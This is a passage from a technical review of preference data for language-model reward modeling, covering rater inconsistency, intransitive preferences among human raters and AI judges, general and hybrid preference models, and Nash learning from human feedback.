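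Having raters judge the same pairs twice helps to show whether they disagree because each one wavers or because their stable preferences differ. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better, but with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

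Some of the other 32 per cent may have judged the answers "about the same" the second time. If all of them had instead chosen the other answer, Birnbaum and Gutierrez's error model would imply a 20 per cent chance that any given choice contradicts the person's true preference. Someone with a consistent ranking of three answers who judged each pair once would then produce a cycle 16 per cent of the time.

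The 68 per cent figure is close to the 65.7 per cent agreement between different raters on AlpacaEval. If both figures applied to the same task, raters' inconsistency in their own judgements could explain almost all the disagreement between them. In a different task, people rated how similar two answers were. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that their ratings were stable when they saw a pair again in reverse order, but that they agreed poorly with one another about overall similarity. They seem to have had consistent but different ideas of what "similar" meant.

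Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters notice when someone changes their recorded choice. Fifty people chose between pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data set and then justified their choices. In a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They did not notice the switch in 91 per cent of 200 such trials, and some praised the answer they had rejected.

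Wu takes this as evidence that people construct preferences when asked for them. But the swap happened after the choice, when the two answers were no longer side by side. Participants may have chosen for good reasons and then forgotten which answer they picked, or trusted the website. They also agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, which is more worrying for developers.

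### Why a rater's answers may not express a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on survey research and psychology to argue in *Position* that developers should check whether raters' answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. People without an opinion may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

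Non-attitudes can make the Bradley–Terry model fail even when they only produce random answers. Suppose 20 per cent of raters toss a coin. The rest fit the model, choosing a over b and b over c 90 per cent of the time, and a over c 98.8 per cent of the time. Overall, raters choose a over b and b over c 82 per cent of the time, so the model predicts 95 per cent for a over c, but the actual figure is 89 per cent. The majorities still give the ranking a, b, c, and a scale with a different link function would fit perfectly.

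A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, using whatever considerations come to mind. Changing the wording or form of the question can therefore change the answer, as in preference reversals. Such answers still contain some information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers one answer in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably use for training. They object to treating changes caused by irrelevant wording or presentation order in the same way.

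Measurement non-invariance means that the same question measures different things in different people. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each rater may answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal the problem. Researchers can look for it by comparing groups whose answers are similar overall but differ on a particular question, or by asking raters how they understood the instructions. If raters disagree because they interpret the question differently, clearer instructions would be a better remedy than a separate reward for each group.

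### Inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two existing data sets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored language models' answers in conversation, and in PluriHarms, people scored how harmful prompts were. For each person, the researchers used a language model to find pairs of scored items with similar prompts, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

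| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median person's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had scored exactly the same prompt and answer from the same model on different occasions. One participant scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?", a reply to "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

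The researchers selected all 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so these proportions do not show how common non-attitudes are in general. The classification also depended on whether the researchers thought someone could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. An inconsistent score for a greeting was therefore almost certain to be classified as a non-attitude, even though the participant may have judged the greeting against other answers or used the scale differently each time.

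The PluriHarms analysis used only seven pairs of prompts, which 100 people had scored. The researchers expected the prompts in four of the pairs to differ in harmfulness, so the 35.7 per cent includes people who noticed a real difference. The other three pairs are better evidence because their prompts had the same meaning in different words. The scores for these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of 281 cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words.

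Neither analysis used direct comparisons between answers, so both are only indirect evidence about the data used to train most reward models. A participant who scores every answer 30 points lower on a bad day will seem inconsistent on a 100-point scale but may still prefer the same answers.

### The effect of removing inconsistent raters

In PluriHarms, people who answered less consistently tended to judge the prompts less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues split the participants at the median of an inconsistency measure, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. The correlation between a person's inconsistency and average score was −0.65. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, though the paper's abstract presents them as the effect of filtering. If each half gave the same number of scores, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall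 average by only about 6.6 points.

Removing highly inconsistent participants also changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Inconsistency may not explain all of these changes, because removing people at random also changes some close votes. For example, if five people split three to two and two of them are removed at random, the majority's verdict changes 30 per cent of the time.

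The argument for filtering is that the errors seem to be biased in one direction, so collecting more judgments of the same kind would not average them out. Inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of it, so developers could not easily screen out inconsistent participants in advance.

A consistency measure can favour people with extreme views. If someone scores every dangerous request between 90 and 100, their scores can never differ by 15 points, while the scores of someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. High harm scores would then correlate with consistency even if everyone were equally careful. People may also be ambivalent about some prompts. One participant gave scores of 93 and 12 to two questions about taking apart an app's code for security research, which can serve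 both defenders and attackers. Removing this participant might reduce noise, or it might make the remaining ratings more one-sided by excluding someone who recognised both uses.

Wu's experiments with reward models help to show when label noise matters. Randomly flipping 10 per cent of the training labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Random flips at a rate e change a Borda score B to e + (1 − 2e)B, which shrinks the gaps between answers but preserves their order until half the labels are wrong. To halve the average gap, Wu had to flip 16 per cent of the labels for a small model and 33 per cent for a larger one. But when Wu flipped the labels of the closest 30 per cent of pairs, the reward models learned almost nothing.

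Filtering is therefore least necessary when errors are random and affect all pairs equally. When errors depend on the content, filtering could improve the ranking, but it could also change whose opinions count. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency produces better reward models. A useful experiment would be to question inconsistent raters again after giving them time to think. If their scores became more consistent, the original inconsistency was probably noise, while stable but mixed judgments would suggest ambivalence.

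An even split can also mean that raters missed a difference they would have cared about. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models this by multiplying the difference in value between two answers by an attention factor β. When β is zero, raters split evenly no matter how large the difference is. When β is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels developers need to learn the same amount. Comparisons alone cannot separate attention from value, so a reward model may treat an error that raters overlooked as one they did not mind.

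### The missing experiment on cycles

No published study appears to have asked the same people to compare every pair in a set of model answers and then checked each person's choices for cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that no curated data set of intransitive human preferences exists. Claims that individual raters have cyclic preferences between AI answers therefore rest on experiments with gambles and similar options. Claims that groups have such preferences rest largely on theories of aggregation, and Liu, Long and colleagues explicitly assume that each rater has a consistent ranking.

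*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* came closest. Its six raters judged the same six answers to each prompt, but the researchers arranged the answers in a circle and paired each only with its neighbours. This covers 6 of the 15 possible pairs, and never all three pairs among any three answers. The only possible cycle of preferences runs through all six answers, and random choices would produce it in only one of every 32 prompts on average.

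Other study designs prevent cycles or create them. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked three reports at once, and the researchers derived the pairwise choices from the rankings, so no cycle could appear. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a "cyclic" data set whose makers used different criteria for different pairs, such as honesty for one and helpfulness for the next. Those cycles come from changing the criterion, so they can appear even if no rater has cyclic preferences.

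The missing experiment, which would count the cycles in each rater's choices between AI answers, is feasible. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024) counted each participant's cycles in choices between possible positions for a map label. Raters of AI answers would also need to repeat their choices, so that researchers could tell cyclic preferences from errors. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes using cycles to measure how unreliable an annotator is, assuming that the annotator applies fixed criteria. If developers dropped everyone with many cycles, they would also drop anyone whose preferences really were cyclic, and so accidentally remove the evidence.

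### Pooled votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena has collected enough votes to test for cycles in a large group's preferences. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) found cycles among lower-ranked chatbots in an early set of 33,000 conversations. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives a more careful estimate from 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The cyclic part made up 4.2 per cent of the squared log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent expected from noise alone (p = 0.008).

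The votes depart slightly from a single scale. The best Bradley–Terry fit loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after allowing for noise, compared with 0.082 bits in Condorcet's example of three equal groups. The votes also combine different people and prompts, either of which can create a cyclic part even when every voter is consistent.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. This is probably because near-copies differ in only a few details, which makes them easier to compare, like Tversky and Russo's similar rectangles. Correcting for this improved the predicted choice probabilities but hardly changed the order of the models.

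### Cycles among AI judges

AI judges are easier to test because researchers can have them compare every pair in both orders. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models to judge sets of three answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, most often when the three answers came from models of similar ability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21 to 23 per cent, not far below the 25 per cent that coin tosses would produce.

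Much of this intransitivity came from position bias. Changing the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three choices on more than 96 per cent of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some cycles even when order made no difference. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased intransitivity. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models.

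Yu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 67.96 per cent for the model Qwen2.5-Max, because they drew a graph of each judge's preferences and counted every answer that belonged to a group connected by a cycle. Suppose a judge compares every pair of seven answers, and its choices fit a single ranking except that it prefers the last answer to the first. All seven answers then belong to one such group, so the measure is 100 per cent, although 20 of the 21 choices fit the ranking. They also treated a choice that changed with the order of the answers as a tie, and ties can help to complete a cycle.

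They then removed about 20 per cent of the training data to make the rest transitive, and trained a smaller judge on it. The judge's score on their measure of inconsistency fell from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent, but its agreement with human raters rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

Rates of intransitivity vary widely between judges. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found violations of transitivity in 4.7 per cent of GPT-4o's judgments of long answers and 15.3 per cent of Gemini 2.5's. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the judging model JEV compared every pair among 80 responses and produced only 639 cycles in 82,160 sets of three. Its choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98 per cent of cases but strong stochastic transitivity in only 80 per cent, so they supported ranking the responses much better than placing them on a numerical scale.

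These results do not establish how people choose. The differences between judges suggest that many cycles reflect a particular model's ability or position bias. HelpSteer2-Preference shows only a small position effect among human raters, who preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two AI judges gave the same verdict on 82 per cent of the research ideas, compared with 44 per cent for human raters. An AI judge may therefore lack the variation in human preferences that could cause cycles, and have biases that people do not share.

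### How much data would confirm transitivity

Most tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis, so failing to reject it may only mean that there is too little data. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead takes the null hypothesis to be that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so rejecting it is positive evidence that majority choices form a ranking.

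Suppose n raters compare each pair of three answers, and most choose a over b, b over c and a over c. The ranking would be wrong if the true majority between a and c did not favour a, or if neither of the other two true majorities favoured the answer that won. The test measures how strongly the data contradict each possibility. If a share x of raters chose the winner of a pair, the evidence against an even split is

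D(x) = 2n · (x log(2x) + (1 − x) log(2(1 − x)))

The test statistic is D for a and c, or the sum of D for the other two pairs, whichever is smaller. If it exceeds 4.23, Toyoda accepts transitivity with a 5 per cent risk of error in large samples. With 100 comparisons per pair and a 60 per cent majority on each, the statistic is 4.03, just below the threshold, but with majorities of 61 per cent it is 4.88. When there are more than three answers, every set of three must pass the test.

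Toyoda simulated the test with 3, 10 and 15 answers and 100 to 900 comparisons per pair. The test wrongly accepted transitivity about 5 per cent of the time in the hardest case, and never in 2,000 attempts when the choice probabilities contained a cycle of 60 per cent majorities. Its power generally rose with the number of comparisons and the size of the majorities. The table gives approximate power from Toyoda's formula for cases where every true majority has the same size.

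| Answers | Majority on every pair | Comparisons per pair | Total judgments | Chance of confirming transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 900 | 2,700 | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 300 | 13,500 | 98% |
| 10 | 55% | 900 | 40,500 | under 1% |

These totals are for a single prompt. The test confirms transitivity only if the statistic reaches 4.23. With one label per pair, the statistic cannot exceed 2 log 2, or 1.39, however many answers raters compare. With three labels per pair, it cannot exceed 4.16, even if the labels are unanimous. Four unanimous labels per pair give 5.55, but the 4.23 threshold is unreliable for such small samples. If raters always prefer a to c but split evenly on the other two pairs, transitivity fails. With four labels per pair, the test would still confirm transitivity in this case 12 per cent of the time.

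HelpSteer2-Preference has several labels for each pair but only two answers per prompt, so it has no sets of three answers to the same prompt. Chatbot Arena has hundreds of votes for some pairs, but among the 32 models in the analysis above, only 74 of 496 possible pairs had at least 100 decisive votes. Toyoda's test needs the same number of comparisons for every pair. Even if the Arena data passed the test, that would confirm a ranking of chatbots averaged over prompts, which might not hold for the answers to any one prompt.

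The test also assumes that all comparisons are independent, which is more plausible for judgments from different raters than for one person's repeated judgments. So it is better suited to confirming that a population has a majority ranking than to showing that an individual's preferences are transitive. Toyoda leaves to future work a similar test for strong stochastic transitivity, which any Bradley–Terry scale must satisfy.

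## Preference models that allow cycles, tested in training

A reward model scores each answer separately, so an answer gets the same score whatever it is compared with. A model that instead scores pairs of answers can represent a cycle. Several research groups have trained such models on the comparisons developers use for reward models, and then used them to train policies. The pair models often do somewhat better on benchmarks. But a scalar reward could in principle get every question on the main benchmarks right, so the results provide little evidence on whether human preferences are cyclic.

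### Reading both answers together

The most direct method is to give a network the prompt and both answers, and train it to output the log-odds that raters choose the first. Dongfu Jiang and colleagues took this approach with PairRM in 2023. In the same year, Rémi Munos and colleagues asked a language model to judge two summaries by answering 1 or 2, and took the score from its output.

A network of this kind can compare the answers in detail and can in principle represent any pattern of choices. However, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* points out, language models do not treat the two positions alike, so swapping the answers can change the result even if developers shuffle the order during training. Averaging over both orders would remove this effect but double the computation. The computation also grows with the square of the number of answers. Five answers form 10 pairs and 100 answers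 form 4,950, whereas a reward model would need to run only 100 times to score 100 answers.

### Blades, chests and skew-symmetric utility

In 2016, Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims proposed a less demanding approach for predicting match results. Their blade-chest model gives each player two lists of numbers, a blade and a chest. A player has an advantage if their blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from theirs. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. It places each object's blade at the chest of the object it beats, so rock's blade is at the chest of scissors, and so on around the cycle. With two-dimensional blades and chests, the model needs 36 independent numbers for ten players, compared with nine for a Bradley–Terry model.

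Another version replaces distances with products. The log-odds of i beating j are then

bᵢ · cⱼ − bⱼ · cᵢ

where b is a blade and c is a chest. Swapping the players reverses the sign, as it should.

Models that allow cycles are harder to fit than Bradley–Terry, whose log-likelihood is concave, so any peak an algorithm finds is the highest one. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) prove in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* that no parametric model with a concave log-likelihood can produce intransitive preferences. This matters less for language models, because training a neural network is already a non-concave problem.

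The economist Peter Fishburn used the same sign rule, φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x), in a 1982 paper on the theory of individual choice. He replaced the utility of each option with a number φ(x, y) for each pair, which is positive when the person prefers x to y. To compare two lotteries, one averages φ over every combination of their outcomes. If φ(x, y) is always a difference u(x) − u(y), this is ordinary expected utility, but other choices of φ allow cycles. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) presents this skew-symmetric utility as the precursor of the model that language-model researchers now use.

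### One vector for each answer

That model is the general preference model, which Yifan Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*. A network reads each answer once and outputs a vector instead of a single score. In the simplest case the vector has two coordinates, and the log-odds of a over b are

s(a over b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

This is the product form of the blade-chest model with one-dimensional blades and chests. Geometrically, one turns a's vector by 90 degrees and takes its inner product with b's. Zhang and colleagues prove that if an operation on vectors reverses the sign when the answers swap and also preserves length, it must consist of such quarter turns in separate planes. The vectors therefore need an even number of coordinates, two for each plane. With k planes, the score is

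s(a over b) = λ₁(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) + … + λₖ(a₂ₖ₋₁b₂ₖ − a₂ₖb₂ₖ₋₁)

where the network computes the weights λ from the prompt. A hundred answers need only a hundred runs of the network, since the products are cheap to calculate.

If each vector has length one, the score in a single plane is the sine of the angle from a to b. Suppose three answers are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The score of the first over the second is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866, and the second over the third and the third over the first have the same score. The logistic function converts 0.866 to 70 per cent, so each answer beats the next 70 per cent of the time. A weight λ of 0.8 would reduce this to 67 per cent and reproduce the votes of Condorcet's three groups, which no set of scalar rewards can do. In training, Zhang and colleagues multiply the scores by ten, so with the same three vectors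 each answer would beat the next almost every time.

The model reduces to Bradley–Terry if each answer's vector is (r, 1), because the score of a over b is then r(a) − r(b). But the main version rescales every vector to length one, which breaks this equivalence when there is only one plane. For example, if a, b and c lie at 0, 90 and 170 degrees, a beats b and b beats c about 73 per cent of the time each, but a beats c only 54 per cent. With a second plane, a spare coordinate can bring each vector to length one, so the model can again reproduce scalar rewards within a limited range.

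With enough planes, the model can fit any table of log-odds. Ten answers need at most five.

### First results

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the general model could learn cycles, using artificial data they had built from an AI's ratings of the answers in UltraFeedback. They made the data cyclic by changing the criterion from pair to pair. The general model predicted every comparison correctly, while the scalar model was right 50 to 63 per cent of the time. A scalar model can get at most 67 per cent right on cycles of three, because any ranking must get at least one of the three pairs wrong.

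They then trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, where a model picks the better of two answers. The scalar model averaged 74.9 and the best general model 82.3 when both started from Gemma-2B, a small Google model. The averages were 90.6 and 91.9 when they started from the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both kinds of model on a version of the same collection and found a much smaller improvement. With Gemma-2B, the general model scored 81.0 and the scalar model 79.8, which was five points more than the scalar model scored in the original paper. Most of the original lead therefore seems to reflect a weak scalar baseline. With Llama, the lead was small even in the original paper, and three of the 16 versions of the general model that Zhang and colleagues tried scored below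 the scalar model. These versions differed in the number of planes and in whether they used rescaled vectors and prompt-dependent weights.

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with each preference model, using two self-play methods, in which a policy learns from comparisons among its own answers. An AI judge compared the policies' answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on AlpacaEval. Policies trained with the general model had the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but they also wrote longer answers in all 12. In the most extreme case, they averaged 3,249 tokens per answer, compared with 1,969 for the scalar model's policy. After a correction for the judge's preference for length, the scalar model's policies had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

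### Adding a scalar reward

Huang and colleagues argue that the general model has trouble representing an answer that beats every member of a cycle. In a single plane, an answer beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it. The members of a three-answer cycle surround the centre, so no half-circle contains them all, and no fourth answer can beat all three.

Two planes are enough to represent a cycle of three answers and a fourth answer that is preferred to all of them. The three answers form the cycle in the first plane and share one position in the second. The fourth has zeros in the first plane and lies a quarter turn behind the others in the second, which gives it a score of 1, or a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, against each of them.

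Huang and colleagues also claim that no fixed number of planes is always enough. However, their proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance, with identical positions in every plane, and then shows that no further vector can beat them all. A model in training can learn different vectors for the same cycle. Their two-plane construction works for cycles of any length, and more generally, one extra plane is always enough to add a dominant answer.

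Their hybrid reward-cyclic model supplies that room explicitly by adding a scalar reward to the general model:

s(a over b) = r(a) − r(b) + cyclic part

The hybrid can represent a dominant answer by giving it a high reward. A reward is equivalent to a plane in which one coordinate always equals 1, so the hybrid is a general model with one extra plane that has this restriction. A large enough general model can represent anything the hybrid can, but the hybrid may learn a mixture of ranking and cycles more easily.

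A synthetic test supports this. Huang and colleagues again used UltraFeedback's ratings to build sets of four answers, in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. The hybrid and a general model with two planes both learned to recognise the dominant answer first, which raised their accuracy from about 50 to 75 per cent, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage faster and finished with higher accuracy. A general model with one plane never learned the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

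The differences were much smaller on RewardBench 2, where most questions involve picking the best of four answers. The table shows average scores over six subjects.

| Preference model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| General, one plane | 55.3 | 70.1 |
| General, two planes | 56.4 | 69.7 |
| Hybrid, one plane and a reward | 57.6 | 71.0 |
| Hybrid, two planes and a reward | 57.1 | 70.7 |

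The general model on its own was no better than the scalar model in three of four cases. The hybrid led in all four, by 0.6 to 1.7 points, but the averages have no error margins. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's lead on Ties, a subject in which several answers are equally correct. However, scores on Ties can only change in steps of 0.98 points, and with Llama the hybrid's lead over the scalar model is just one step.

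The ablations, which remove one component at a time, also gave inconsistent results. Removing the prompt-dependent weights, the limit on the reward or the rescaling of vectors lowered the average in nine of 12 cases and raised it in three. The highest Llama score, 71.3, came from a version without rescaled vectors.

The size of the cyclic part also doesn't measure how cyclic preferences are, because that part is purely cyclic only if the answers' vectors average zero. In the Gemma hybrid with one plane, their average was (0.13, −0.51), more than half as long as a single vector. Some answers therefore do better than others on average in the cyclic part, which means it also contains some of the ranking. A Hodge decomposition, which Okahara and colleagues use, would move these average differences into the scores.

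### Policies trained with the hybrid

Huang and colleagues next trained Llama policies with each preference model for three rounds of self-play. In one version of the hybrid, the scalar part had weight 1 + 1/√t in round t and the cyclic part had weight 1 − 1/√t. The table shows results after the third round, with preference models based on Gemma-2B (2B) and Llama-3.1-8B (8B). AlpacaEval figures are win rates corrected for length, Arena-Hard figures are win rates on difficult prompts, and MT-Bench figures are scores for conversations on a ten-point scale.

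| Preference model | AlpacaEval 2B / 8B | Arena-Hard 2B / 8B | MT-Bench 2B / 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 33.1 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| Scalar | 40.1 / 40.6 | 40.9 / 43.7 | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| General | 40.3 / 41.1 | 42.1 / 41.2 | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| Hybrid, fixed weights | 43.0 / 40.6 | 43.6 / 44.6 | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| Hybrid, changing weights | 44.8 / 41.9 | 46.8 / 44.7 | 8.24 / 7.86 |

With the smaller preference model, the hybrid with changing weights was best on every benchmark. With the larger one, it beat the scalar model by about one point on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but did worse on MT-Bench than both the scalar model and the starting policy. The larger hybrid scored about 13 points higher than the smaller one on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it was weaker on all three benchmarks. Accuracy on such a test is evidently a poor guide to how well a preference model will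 train a policy.

The changing weights also make it hard to attribute the results to the cycles. In the first round, the cyclic part has a weight of 0 and the scalar part a weight of 2. By the third, the cyclic weight has risen only to 0.42, and the scalar weight is still 1.58. When Huang and colleagues reversed the schedule, so that the cyclic part dominated, the larger model's AlpacaEval result fell from 41.9 to 38.7. With both weights fixed at 1, it was 40.6. The best results came from training mostly on the scalar part. Isolating the effect of the cycles would require repeating the training with the same scalar weights and the cyclic weight held at 0 throughout.

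The researchers checked the AI judge they used for AlpacaEval. One person compared 500 pairs of answers and agreed with the judge on 442 of them, and two other AI judges ranked three of the methods in the same order. The judge is therefore a reasonable substitute for that person in judging single pairs, but the check did not test for cycles.

### A larger gain from online training

Umer and colleagues report a much larger improvement. They modified group relative policy optimisation, in which the policy writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. They replaced the scalar reward with a general preference model with three planes. For each of eight answers, they calculated its average score against the other seven in each plane, put the planes on a common scale, and combined them into one number.

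The resulting policy won 56.5 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons after correction for length, compared with 41.9 per cent for a policy trained by the same procedure with a scalar reward. Its answers were also shorter (1,600 tokens against 1,893). It led on three other benchmarks, including MT-Bench, by 0.6 points, and WildBench, a set of real users' requests, by 2.6 points out of 100. Umer and colleagues compared the policies after three passes through the data, when the scalar version was already past its peak.

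Cycles within a group cannot explain this gain, because averaging each answer's comparisons removes them. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart each win one comparison and lose the other by the same amount, so each averages zero. In general, the cyclic part of a Hodge decomposition sums to zero for every answer. A cycle can still affect training indirectly, since an answer's average depends on which other answers the policy currently produces.

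The results for different numbers of planes support the same conclusion. One plane can represent a cycle but gave only 44.2 per cent, while two gave 51.9 and three gave 56.5. Putting the planes on a common scale also mattered. When Umer and colleagues standardised all the planes together, the result fell by about four points and the answers grew longer. A mechanism that reduces the weight of any plane that begins to dominate and temporarily raises the KL penalty added another 3.7 points.

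These findings suggest that the policy benefits from several measures of quality when it cannot exploit any single one. Several scalar rewards might provide the same benefit. A fairer baseline would use separate rewards for attributes such as accuracy and verbosity, as ArmoRM does, with the same scaling and safeguard.

Umer and colleagues also tested the two self-play methods from Zhang and colleagues' paper on more benchmarks, using 8-billion-parameter preference models of each kind. With these methods, the general model made almost no difference, raising MT-Bench scores by 0.10 and 0.16 and changing WildBench scores by −0.9 and +0.1 points. The advantage of a general model therefore depends heavily on the training method.

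### What the benchmarks can show

Each RewardBench prompt has one answer labelled better and another labelled worse. Most RewardBench 2 questions have one good answer among four. A scalar model could get all of these questions right by giving the good answers higher scores, so the labels never require a cycle. With Llama, the hybrid with one plane made its largest gains over the scalar model on the Focus subject and on factual accuracy, by 3.8 points each, but lost 4.4 points on mathematics. Preferences based on factual accuracy are especially unlikely to be cyclic.

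A simpler explanation is that the general model is more flexible. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026), the scalar model is simpler but less expressive. For ten answers, the scalar model has nine free numbers. A general model whose vectors can have any length has 17 with one plane and 39 with three. A network computes these numbers from the text, so it cannot choose them freely, but having more of them gives it more ways to fit one comparison without disturbing others. Limits on the scores might also help by preventing the very large gaps that unanimous labels encourage.

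A preference model can be flexible without involving cycles. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models to the choices of seven language models. Each language model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks, and the researchers tested predictions on pairs left out of the fitting. The mixture often predicted better than a single scale for moral dilemmas and the half-lives of isotopes, but gained little or nothing for jokes and city populations.

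Choices were inconsistent even on questions with right answers. A mixture of rankings fitted to one model's choices about city populations placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of the component rankings and 41st in the main one. A general preference model might fit such errors with a cyclic part, although a question about population isn't about preference. Chawla and colleagues did not include a model with cycles in their comparison, so it remains unknown whether one would have predicted these choices better than a mixture of rankings.

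The missing experiment on raters' cycles would also test these models more informatively. Researchers could train a scalar model, a mixture and a general preference model on some of the pairs that raters had judged, then test how well each predicts the rest. The strongest evidence for cycles would be the general model correctly predicting that raters who prefer a to b and b to c would also choose c over a. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) offers a statistical method that allows intransitive choices and tolerates missing pairs, so such a study might not need every comparison.

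## Policies trained to a Nash equilibrium

When preferences form a cycle, no answer beats all the others, so training has no single best answer to aim for. One way to solve this is to compare whole policies instead, and aim for a policy that raters would prefer at least half the time over any other.

### A game between two policies

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this search as a game. Two players each choose a policy, both policies answer the same prompt, and a rater picks the better answer. The first player receives the probability that the rater picks the first policy's answer, which is the sum over all pairs of answers of

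π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y over y′)

and the second player receives the remaining probability. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than half. A Nash policy guarantees half whatever the rival does. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that one always exists, as long as policies may choose between answers at random.

Suppose raters choose a over b 90 per cent of the time, b over c 70 per cent and c over a 60 per cent. If they compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores are 0.69 for a, 0.14 for c and 0 for b. Training on these scores with a weak KL penalty produces a policy that nearly always answers a. A policy that always answers c would beat it about 60 per cent of the time.

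The Nash policy answers a, b and c with probabilities 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7. Against it, a rival that always answers a wins

2/7 · 0.5 + 1/7 · 0.9 + 4/7 · 0.4 = 0.5

of the time. The same calculation gives exactly one half for b and for c, so no mixture of the three can do better. In a cycle of three answers, each answer's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Here a beats b by 80 percentage points, b beats c by 40 and c beats a by 20, so c, a and b appear in the ratio 80 : 40 : 20. Raters choose c in only 45 per cent of its comparisons, but the policy needs it to hold off a rival that always answers a.

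In voting theory, Germain Kreweras described this solution in 1965, and Fishburn analysed it in 1984 as the maximal lottery, which picks the winner by a random draw with odds set by voters' pairwise preferences. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) lists two other names, the minimax winner and the von Neumann winner. The name "von Neumann winner" comes from work on duelling bandits, a problem in which a learner repeatedly tries two options and observes only which one won.

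If one answer is a Condorcet winner and there is no KL penalty, the Nash policy always gives that answer. If a policy sometimes gave a different answer, a rival that always gave the Condorcet winner would tie when their answers matched and win more than half the time when they differed. The rival would therefore win more than half the time overall, which no rival can do against a Nash policy. In the earlier example of five raters, the Nash policy always answers z, although Bradley–Terry ranks x first.

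*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also considers preferences without a Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside the group. If no two answers are tied, a Nash policy gives only answers from the Smith set, and it mixes at least two of them when the set has several members.

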